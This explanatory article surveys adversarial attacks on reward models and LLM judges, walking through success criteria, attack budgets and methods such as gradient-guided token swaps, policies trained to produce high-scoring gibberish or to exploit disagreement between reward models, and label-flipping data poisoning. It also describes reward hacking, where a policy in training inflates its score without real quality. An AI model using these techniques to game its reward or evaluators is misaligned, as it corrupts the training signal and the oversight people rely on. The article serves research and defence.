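# When adversarial attacks on preference models succeed and when they fail

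## What are preference models, and what counts as an attack on one?

A preference model, which most engineers call a reward model, is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers build these models because human judgement is slow and expensive. Training a chatbot can require judgements on millions of answers, far more than anyone could pay people to read. An adversarial attack exploits the difference between the model's score and human judgement. The attacker finds text that scores well but that a careful reader would not rate any higher. Some of these attacks work almost every time while others fail on the same model, and researchers have no tested explanation for the difference.

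Researchers used human comparisons to train other systems before they used them to train chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and these choices replaced the reward that an environment would normally supply. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the method to train language models to summarise Reddit posts, and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Those models are now outdated, but the method is still the usual one, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it.

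### Training on pairs

Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that a person chose and one that they rejected. Developers start from an ordinary language model and add a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single score, r. The scores are arbitrary at first, but training adjusts the model's weights until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

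To connect scores with choices, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and that also underlies chess ratings. The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a hidden positive strength. An item's chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^r, so that r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

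P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. For each pair in the dataset, training then reduces the quantity

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Minimising the average of this loss amounts to finding the weights under which the recorded human choices are most probable.

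Suppose a preference model scores the better of two answers 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model gives the better answer an 82% chance of being preferred, and the loss on the pair is 0.20. An attacker then changes the worse answer in a way that adds 2.0 to its score without improving it. The worse answer now scores 2.5 and ranks first. The gap is −0.5, and the better answer's chance of being preferred drops to 38%. During training, the loss on this pair would rise to 0.97 because the label shows which answer is better, but no such label is available when the model is in use.

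The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single score means little without other texts' scores to compare it with. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, but this is a convention, and other reward models use other scales.

The loss also determines how much each pair affects the model. A training step moves the two scores apart in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice, which is 0.18 at a gap of 1.5 and under 0.01 at a gap of 5. Pairs in which the recorded choice already scores much higher therefore have almost no further effect. The loss covers only text in the dataset, so the score for text unlike the training examples, which researchers call out of distribution, is an extrapolation and may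 be poor.

Even on familiar text, the model learns whatever predicts people's choices, which may not be quality. The standard example is length, which a writer could exploit by padding a text to raise its score. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

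### Other scorers, and their uses

A scorer here is any learned model that rates or ranks text, and a reward model is one kind. A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning. Its training data label the steps of worked solutions as correct, incorrect or sometimes neutral, so it needs no pairs of rival answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several ways to combine the step scores into one, including the mean, the minimum and a sum weighted towards later steps. A solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 has a mean of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.2. An attacker can raise the mean by adding steps that score well, but raising the minimum requires removing the bad step or getting it a higher score.

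An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts, often with no extra training. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) defines it as a function of the texts under evaluation and a context, which includes the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples. A judge can grade a single text (absolute scoring), pick the better of two (pairwise comparison), or rank several. It receives its instructions and the text under evaluation as one stream of words, so the text's author can try to insert a sentence that works as an instruction. People don't give grading instructions to a reward model that only outputs a number, but inserted text may still change its score.

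Generative reward models fall between these two. Developers train them to write out an assessment before giving a preference. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) treats them as a third family beside prompted judges and single-number reward models. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they handle out-of-distribution data better than models that output only a score, but the textbook's author finds that they tend to do worse than existing reward models on the usual tests. Both claims concern accuracy on texts not written to deceive the scorer, so neither shows which family is harder to attack.

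Scorers have three main uses. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts; the scorer rates them; and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats, often thousands of times. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and the full reward in the summarisation study was

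reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, π_start(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is partly meant to keep the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It limits how far the policy can move into out-of-distribution text, but it does not correct the reward model's scores on that text.

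Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. A system samples n answers to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the top one. This optimises less strongly against the scorer than training the policy does, but it still favours answers that the scorer overrates. The third use is grading and ranking. LLM judges determine the rankings on many chatbot benchmarks, and search engines rank passages with close relatives of reward models. The text being scored often comes from someone with a stake in the result.

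### What an attack is

An attack on a scorer is a change that raises a text's score without raising its quality. If y is the original answer and y′ the changed one, then

score(y′) > score(y), while quality(y′) ≤ quality(y)

Both conditions are necessary. Raising an answer's score by fixing an error is not an attack, because the answer improved. Nor is a garbled answer that scores badly, because the preference model scored it correctly. The score is easy to read, but assessing quality requires a gold judgement, the verdict a study treats as true. This may come from people, a stronger model or a known correct answer. A mistake in the gold judgement can make a real improvement look like an attack, or hide a real attack.

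Some cases are indisputable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) produced strings of meaningless fragments that averaged 43.78 on a leading reward model, while reference answers from GPT-5 averaged 17.48. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 26 points means odds of more than a hundred billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. Random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) averaged −3.42, so a person or process has to find the particular gibberish that scores well.

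*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) distinguishes two broad ways attackers can alter a text. A perturbation edits the characters or words already there, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym. Content injection adds new text, such as an unrelated sentence. A universal attack is one fixed addition that raises the score of many texts, so it takes little effort to reuse. An attack transfers when it also works on a scorer or set of problems other than the one the attacker used to find it.

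Attackers also differ in their access to the scorer and the effort they can make. A white-box attacker has the scorer's weights and can compute gradients, which show the small changes to the input that would raise the score fastest. A black-box attacker sees at most the scorer's outputs. The attack budget is the number of edits, queries or training steps the attacker may use. Tamber and colleagues, for example, allow up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidate texts in each. Studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet the study's criterion for fooling the scorer.

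Developers can defend a preference model with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attack examples or from worst-case changes to its inputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs around it, which is a harder test than replaying an old attack.

### Three attackers

The clearest example of an attacker is an author who wants their text to score highly. This could be a company that wants its chatbot to top a benchmark, or someone who plants passages in a search collection so that advertising or misinformation ranks first. The author acts deliberately and controls the text, but may never see the scorer's weights or even its scores.

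A policy in training has no such purpose. The optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the score, so an empty phrase that raises the score becomes more common. This is reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not. Tamber and colleagues nevertheless treat the policy as an adversary. The comparison is fair for testing a scorer, because the search is persistent and receives new scores at every step. It is wrong about motive, because reward hacking can happen even when everyone involved wants the scorer to work.

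Other attackers corrupt the training data so that the preference model itself learns to score wrongly. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers an adversary who can flip a limited number of preference labels but cannot change the answers. This could be a hired annotator, someone who bribes annotators, or the owner of fake accounts. The adversary may want to promote certain outcomes or demote them, for example by making a chatbot less likely to show vaccine information. Demotion reverses the usual definition of an attack, since it lowers the score of text that deserves a higher one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the annotator who can change only labels as arguably the most realistic threat of this type. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker swaps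 chosen and rejected answers only on a targeted topic.

A flipped label can affect training more than an honest one because the loss function produces a larger correction when a label contradicts the model's scores. For the earlier pair, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, an honest label pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.18, while a flipped one pushes them together with a strength of 0.82, more than four times as hard. Flipped labels are also hard to spot because preferences have no correct answers to check them against. Even the researchers in the 2020 summarisation study agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, so a malicious label can pass for an ordinary difference of taste.

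### The puzzle

In published results, the same scorer can resist one attack and fail against another, so scorers don't divide neatly into strong and weak. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to fool a reward model and succeeded on 100% of test prompts. Synonym swaps and style rewrites, both borrowed from older work on text classifiers, succeeded on none by the same strict criterion. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found a process reward model that resisted optimised tokens, yet ordinary reinforcement learning drove its score to the maximum while the policy's accuracy fell to 0%. Neither comparison isolates a cause, because the successful attacks generated answers from scratch and the failed ones altered existing text.

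## How do researchers decide that an attack has succeeded?

Researchers count successes differently, which explains some of the gap between attacks that always work and attacks that never do. An attack success rate depends on what the attacked text has to beat, who or what judges its quality, how many attempts are allowed and which prompts are tested. Studies that differ on all four still call their result an attack success rate.

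### What the attacked text has to beat

Most studies of reward models start with a pair of answers and count an attack as successful if the worse one ends up with the higher score. The earlier pair had scores of 2.0 and 0.5. An edit that raises the worse answer's score to 1.2 without improving the answer causes a scoring error, but it fails by this criterion because the answer still ranks second. It would succeed under a looser criterion that counts any rise in score.

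Tamber and colleagues used both criteria in one study. Editing the words of a rejected answer counted as a success if the answer then outscored the chosen one, while inserting an unrelated sentence into the chosen answer counted if it raised that answer's score at all. Against a reward model with no special defences, word swaps proposed by a second language model succeeded 99.3% of the time and inserted sentences 2.3%. These rates don't show which kind of change is more dangerous, because the swapping attack could try up to 131,072 candidate texts per answer, while each insertion was a single attempt with a random sentence. Counting any rise as a success can also be misleading, because some word swaps are sensible, as Tamber and colleagues note, and a slightly higher score afterwards may mean nothing.

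Another option is to require the attacked text to beat a reference answer, as Zhang and colleagues did when they compared gibberish with answers from GPT-5. How hard this is depends on the quality of the reference. Where many texts compete, as in a search engine, researchers can report the attacked text's average rank or how often it comes first, and these two measures can give very different results. If an attack moves nine out of ten texts from tenth place to second and leaves the other in tenth, the average rank improves from 10 to 2.8, even though no text comes first.

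Some scorers return a verdict instead of a number. For example, an LLM judge may be given a question, a reference solution and a candidate answer, and reply yes or no depending on whether the answer matches the solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges with ten answers that had no content, some of them only punctuation and others a stock phrase for opening a solution. It reported the false positive rate, the share of these answers that the judge accepted. Most other studies face the difficulty of assessing an answer's quality, which doesn't arise here because the answers are empty.

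### A standard and a strict criterion

Bukharin and colleagues measured the same attacks in two ways. Write r for the score from the reward model under attack, g for the gold score, y₁ for the attacker's answer and y₂ for the answer it competes with. The standard criterion is

r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) while g(x, y₁) < g(x, y₂)

and the strict one is

z_r(x, y₁) > 0 and z_g(x, y₁) < −1.96

A z-score is how many standard deviations a score is above or below the average, here the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. To meet the strict criterion, an answer must score above average on the reward model and exceptionally low on the gold judgement. The paper describes the cut-off of −1.96 as the bottom 5% of ordinary answers. If the scores are normally distributed, only 2.5% fall below −1.96, and the bottom 5% begins at about −1.64, so the test is harder to pass than the description suggests.

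The second criterion is needed because an attack can meet the first by luck. Two nearly identical answers will get slightly different gold scores, and the difference may happen to favor the attacker. The synonym swaps succeeded on 18.8% of the 128 test prompts by the standard criterion but on none by the strict one. A policy trained for too long against the reward model had a success rate of 7.6% by the standard criterion and 1.3% by the strict one. The purpose-built attack, a policy trained to find answers on which two reward models disagree, had a 100% success rate by both.

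Swapping synonyms in a mediocre answer usually leaves it mediocre, so it will not meet a criterion that demands terrible text, however high its score climbs. The 0% result therefore does not prove that synonym swaps cannot fool the scorer. The strict criterion measures how bad an answer the attacker can get past the scorer, which is useful to know, but it rules out most light editing in advance. This explains part of the difference between 100% and 0% in this experiment.

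### Who supplies the gold judgement

In that experiment the gold scores came from a larger reward model that had also labelled the training data, so its verdicts were correct by construction. Published reward models have no such answer key. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of them, they asked people, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B to compare the answers, and applied only the standard criterion. The success rates were:

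| Reward model | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Synonym swaps | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Trained policy | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Synonym swaps | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Trained policy | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Synonym swaps | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Trained policy | 79% | 76% | 82% |

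All three judges agree that the trained policy is the better attack, but they disagree about which reward model resists it. According to human judges, the attack succeeded about equally often against Llama-Nemotron 70B (83%) and Nemotron-4 340B (79%). Llama 405B's judgments put the rates at 24% and 82%, which alone would suggest that Llama-Nemotron 70B is much more robust.

Some of the disagreement may come from procedure. Four annotators, who did not know which attack had produced which answer, labelled 50 samples per method and could call two answers similar in quality. The language models compared answers to 128 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. This guards against a judge that favours whichever answer comes first, but it also lowers the reported success rate when a judge contradicts itself. That could help explain Llama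 405B's 1% and 2% on synonym swaps, where the two answers are almost the same. The standard errors are about five points for the human figure of 83% and four for DeepSeek-R1's 71%, so the difference between those two may be due to chance, but the drop to 24% is far too large for that.

### When the judge is fooled as well

Bukharin and colleagues suspect that some of the attacks fooled their model judges. When the reward model and the judge both prefer a garbled answer, the researchers record that the reward model was right. The better an attack works on language models in general, the more of its successes go uncounted.

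How many disappear depends on how closely the two models' mistakes coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a scorer and a judge each wrongly accept 30% of bad texts. If their errors are independent, 9% of bad texts fool both, and the judge misses 30% of the scorer's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.36, nearly 17% fool both and the judge misses 55%.

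An obvious precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the reward model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture, and Llama 405B gave its oddly low figure on the only one of the three reward models built on Llama. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the policy that attacked Llama-Nemotron also found a different weakness, nonsense buried in the middle of a long answer, which a judge from any family might overlook. Changing families also may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, changing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they read the activations another way. They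 used fixed claims that nobody had written to mislead a model, so the overlap under attack could be larger or smaller. A stronger judge isn't a sure remedy either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve.

A judge's errors can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate throughout. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the expected result as

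reported rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false alarm rate is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In one example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge has a hit rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 16%, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, the rates are 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the judge's error rates on the two systems.

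The largest check of such errors against human labels concerns a related problem, how well judges decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Researchers use these judges to count successful jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to comply with a request it should refuse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on replies from four chatbots under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%, the judges' average accuracy was 57% by one of the paper's figures and 53% by another. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful did not fix the problem, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

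These results describe hard cases, because people labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded most plain refusals, which any judge should get right. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled replies (22%) were harmful, although it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. The four judges also date from 2024. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio models, annotators labelled replies the judge had called safe as well as ones it had called unsafe, and the judge matched the blinded annotators on 454 of 500. "Near chance" is therefore too harsh a description of model judges in general, but it may be fair when an attack has made the output strange.

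In both studies the judges mostly erred by calling harmless replies harmful, which inflates the measured success rate of jailbreaks. With preference models, a fooled judge usually lowers the measured rate, because an attack counts as a success only if the judge recognises the attacked answer as worse. An attacker can still inflate the rate by generating many answers and keeping those that the scorer rates highly and the judge rejects, since some of them will be good answers that the judge has misread.

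### How many tries the attacker gets

Repeated attempts make this worse, because each one gives the judge another chance to err. One jailbreak method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tried each request up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it initially had the highest success rate. After the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people confirmed, it had the lowest.

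Even with a perfect judge, more tries mean more successes. If each try has a chance p of working and the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 92% chance in 256. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one jailbreak got a single try per request and had a reported success rate of 31%, while another got 392 tries and had a rate of 89%. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The researchers also sent each original request, unmodified, 50 times to Llama 2, a model from 2023, with the randomness of its replies turned up. At least one reply counted as a success on 83% of requests, while the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%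 in an earlier study that used a different judge.

The formula applies to a single prompt, and prompts differ. Suppose that half of them have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half cannot succeed at all. The average chance per try is still 1%, but the average success rate after 100 tries is 43% instead of 63%, and it can never exceed 50%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in data on maths problems and jailbreaks. Success on each problem followed the formula, but the average rose much more slowly because a few problems had very low success rates. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the variation between prompts with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large n, the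 share of prompts on which no try has succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where α is small if many prompts are almost immune. With α at 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many tries.

Attacks on reward models depart from the formula for other reasons too. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, but a reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed attempt. In a search, each new text is made by editing earlier ones. Tamber and colleagues kept the 16 best versions after every round and edited those again. Such similar texts tend to fail together, so 256 candidates are worth fewer than 256 independent tries, and the formula can overestimate the chance of success. It can also underestimate it, because each round starts from higher-scoring text than the last and the chance of success can grow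 as the search goes on.

A fixed list of attacks raises the same problem on a smaller scale. On one set of questions in the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted the ten empty answers 10.4% of the time on average and the most effective one 28.9% of the time. An attacker who could submit all ten to every question would succeed at least 28.9% of the time, and about 69% of the time if the ten worked independently. GPT-4o is now an old model, but there was a similar gap for Claude 4, from 2025, which accepted the empty answers 0.7% of the time on average and the most effective one 4.1% of the time.

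Tamber and colleagues tested the effect of the attacker's budget, though on a search engine's retrieval model rather than a reward model. Their attack made crude edits to characters and words, and they ran it against an ordinary version of the model and one trained to resist it. With the smaller budget, up to 128 rounds of 64 candidates each, the attack succeeded 72.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 9.3% against the hardened one. With the larger budget, 512 rounds of 256 candidates, those rates rose to 99.7% and 78.0%. The defence mostly increased the amount of searching an attack needed, but a researcher with only the smaller budget would have reported that it stopped most attacks.

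The larger search examined 16 times as many candidates. If it were equivalent to 16 independent runs of the smaller search, the formula would predict a 79% success rate against the hardened model, very close to the actual result. The match is probably a coincidence, since the larger search also went four times deeper, but the result shows that a 9% success rate can be a poor guide to what a patient attacker would achieve.

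Large attack budgets can push every success rate close to 100%, and the rates then no longer separate strong scorers from weak ones. Tamber and colleagues therefore also report the average number of editing rounds, counting an attack that never succeeds as 512 rounds. On their undefended reward model, crude edits and model-guided word swaps had similar success rates (93.3% and 99.3%), but the crude edits took 98 rounds on average and the word swaps took 49.

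Unequal numbers of attempts cannot explain every difference in attack results. In the experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, the synonym attack was weaker than the trained policy even though it made at least 50 attempts per prompt and the policy made only four. That count excludes the policy's training, which took about 12 hours on 16 processors.

### Which prompts enter the test

Tamber and colleagues took their reward-model tests from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with one chosen answer and three rejected ones. Before sampling 100 prompts, they removed every prompt on which any of the models under evaluation already scored a rejected answer above the chosen one. Without such a filter, an attacker could succeed on those prompts by doing nothing. There would have been many of them, because the undefended model's accuracy on the full benchmark was only 65.3%.

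The filter keeps only the prompts that every model judged correctly before the attack. On these prompts, the chosen answer probably leads by a wider margin than on the benchmark as a whole, so an attack has to shift the scores further. Success rates and edit counts from this sample may therefore overstate the models' robustness on closer calls, such as two decent answers that differ in one detail. The sample also depends on which models are in the study. Adding a weak model would remove more prompts and could change the measured robustness of every other model.

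## Does success depend on how the attack is found?

Researchers have attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model, in at least seven ways. Success rates ranged from 0% for random tokens to 100% for text from one policy trained against the model. Tamber and colleagues tested the edits and inserted sentences in the table below, and Zhang and colleagues tested the random tokens and trained policies.

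| How the attacker found the text | Access to the reward model | What the text had to beat | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | None | GPT-5's answer | 0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | None | The same answer without the sentence | 2.0% |
| Crude edits to characters and words | Scores | The benchmark's chosen answer | 84.0% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | Weights | The benchmark's chosen answer | 88.0% |
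| Word swaps proposed by a language model | Scores | The benchmark's chosen answer | 93.7% |
| Trained policy, mismatched vocabularies | Scores | GPT-5's answer | 97.6% |
| Trained policy, shuffled vocabulary | Scores | GPT-5's answer | 100% |

The two attacks that didn't use the model's scores almost always failed. The other five used the scores to decide what to try next, and all of them succeeded at least 84% of the time. Smaller gaps in the table are less meaningful because the attacked texts did not all have to beat the same thing. Access to the model's weights made no obvious difference. Only the gradient-guided swaps need the weights, and their success rate lies between those of two attacks that don't.

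### Swapping tokens and words

A gradient-guided attack starts from a finished answer and replaces one token at a time. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a 500-token answer allows about 64 million single-token swaps, and trying them all would mean running the reward model once for each swap.

The gradient narrows these down. Inside the model, every token is a list of numbers, or vector. One backward pass through the model gives a gradient g for each position in the text, which shows how the score would respond to small changes in the vector there. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is

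change in score ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

Here e_a and e_b are the two tokens' vectors, and the dot means multiplying their difference by g, number by number, and adding up the results. This estimate is quick enough to compute that the attack can rank every possible swap. But it is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so the attack runs the reward model on a shortlist of swaps and keeps the one that raises the real score most. It then repeats the process with a new gradient.

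The best-known versions are HotFlip (2018) and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG, 2023). The gradient can be rough because the real score decides each swap. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a learned model's prediction and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

Tamber and colleagues compared gradient-guided swaps with their two other editing attacks on a reward model they had trained, using the same prompts, budget and criterion. The gradient-guided swaps succeeded 95.3% of the time and took 94 rounds on average, hardly better than the crude edits, which need no access to the weights. Word swaps proposed by a language model took about half as many rounds. The gradient helped much more on a search engine's retrieval model. All three attacks succeeded nearly every time there, but the gradient-guided swaps needed only 16 rounds, compared with 34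 for the language model's swaps and 63 for the crude edits.

Gradient-based attacks can also work on process reward models. Tiwari and colleagues optimised 100 tokens against a small one and raised its reward on eight flawed solutions from 0.11 to 0.95. Optimising a single vector also raised the reward substantially, but that vector may not correspond to a real token, in which case no one could type it.

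Synonym substitution adds the restriction that the edited text should keep its meaning. TextFooler, a 2020 method for attacking text classifiers, first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the model's output changes. Starting with the words that matter most, it finds words with similar vectors and discards any that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. It then keeps the replacement that changes the output most. Bukharin and colleagues used this approach to generate 50 or 100 variants of each answer (their paper gives both figures) and selected those that raised the reward model's score most.

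Both attacks replace words, but synonym swaps succeeded 18.8% of the time by the standard criterion, while model-guided swaps succeeded 99.3% of the time. One reason is that the model-guided attack had a much larger budget. Another is that its replacements only had to fit the context, so they could change the meaning.

The criterion for success matters too, because Tamber and colleagues did not check whether the edited answer was still worse. In one example they print, the rejected answer complies with a harmful request. After 195 swaps, its last steps are garbled text that includes warnings against misuse. A reader might well prefer the edited answer to the original, though not to the refusal it outscored. The poor result for synonym swaps is therefore weak evidence about word swaps in general.

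Bukharin and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite answers in five styles, including Shakespearean English, biblical prose and satire. This never succeeded, even by the standard criterion. The reward model and the gold model may have been affected by style in the same way, since the reward model was trained on the gold model's labels and both came from the Llama family.

### Training a policy to exploit disagreement

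A trained policy can write new answers, whereas an editing attack changes an existing one. Rewarding the policy only for a high score is a poor way to find attacks, because good answers also score high. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times as long as was useful, it often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. An attacker also needs some sign that an answer is bad, and asking people to judge every attempt would be expensive.

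Their method, Adv-RM, gets this sign from a second reward model. In the synthetic experiment, the two models learned from the same preferences but saw the data in a different order, so they could make different mistakes on unfamiliar text. The policy earned

reward = R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

reward = R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the second model, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold T(x) is the average R₁ score of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the second model's dislike counted for much more than the target's approval. C is a penalty large enough to make any answer below the threshold a bad choice. (The paper lists it as −25, but in this formula it has to be positive to work as a penalty.)

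Suppose λ is 10, C is 25 and the threshold is 0. A good answer that scores 1 on both models earns a reward of 1 − 10 = −9. An answer that scores 0.5 on the target and −3 on the second model earns 0.5 + 30 = 30.5. An answer that scores −0.5 and −5 misses the threshold and earns −0.5 − 25 = −25.5. The policy therefore learns to write text that scores a little above average on the target and very low on the second model.

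After training, a filter keeps only answers that pass the threshold and have an R₁ − λR₂ value more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. For the test, the researchers sampled four answers per prompt and selected the one with the largest value. This attack succeeded on every test prompt.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
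|---|---|
| Full method | 92.9% |
| Without the filter | 73.3% |
| With equal weights on the two models | 16.4% |
| Without the threshold | 0% |

The 92.9% is below 100% because it matches the strict result on the training prompts. The arithmetic above suggests why the other parts matter. With equal weights, an answer that scores 5 and 1 earns 4, while one that scores 0.5 and −3 earns only 3.5, so the policy is rewarded more for an answer that both models score above zero. Without the threshold, the answer that scored −0.5 and −5 would earn 49.5, so the policy could earn a high reward by writing text that both models score below zero. Every version used the same reinforcement learning, so the large differences come from what the policy was rewarded for and which of its answers the researchers kept.

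The second model is useful only when the two models disagree strongly. R₁ − λR₂ had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on the attack's answers. The method can also miss bad text that both models overrate, because the policy gets little or no reward for finding it.

The attack found a different weakness in each of three published reward models from 2024. Skywork-Gemma 27B gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B could reward a long answer that had nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron-4 340B sometimes gave unexpectedly high scores to text without punctuation.

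These weaknesses may partly reflect the choice of second model, since the policy searches for text that the attacked model and the second model score differently. The second model was Llama-Nemotron 70B in the attacks on the other two models and an in-house model in the attack on Llama-Nemotron itself. The researchers also suspect that their attack examples are not very diverse, which could happen if the policy found one trick that worked and kept repeating it. Finding one weakness in a model therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the others.

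### Searching outside readable language

Zhang and colleagues didn't need a second reward model because they made the policy produce gibberish. Gibberish is a bad answer to almost any prompt, so a high score is clearly a mistake. Their method, TOMPA, exploits the way language models handle text as a series of numbers, where each number stands for one token in the vocabulary.

The policy first writes an ordinary answer. A mapping then converts each of the answer's token numbers to a token in the reward model's vocabulary, which turns the answer into nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write whatever led to a high score. Because the mapping never changes, the policy can gradually learn which ordinary words turn into high-scoring nonsense. The policy needs only the scores and has no access to the reward model's weights or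 gradients.

The researchers tried two mappings. The first used a policy and a reward model with different vocabularies and left the token numbers unchanged. For example, Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and the Llama vocabulary turned its token numbers back into text. The second randomly shuffled a vocabulary that the policy and the reward model shared.

Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, and the optimiser compared each score with the others in the group:

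advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely. Only relative scores matter here, so the policy can improve even when all eight answers score far below a real answer. The researchers also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

On 100 new prompts, with eight answers to each, the attack with mismatched vocabularies beat GPT-5's answer 97.6% of the time, and its average score was 33.64, nearly twice GPT-5's. All 800 answers from the shuffled version beat GPT-5's. Before training, the shuffled answers had averaged −18.15, and only nine of 800 had succeeded. The shuffle was the same before and after training, so the improvement came from training the policy.

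The attack also worked on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model from the same series built on a different language model. It succeeded 97.9% of the time with mismatched vocabularies and 92.9% with the shuffle, compared with 1.0% for random tokens. But the margins were much smaller. GPT-5's answers scored 8.12 on average, while the two attacks averaged 16.86 and 14.81.

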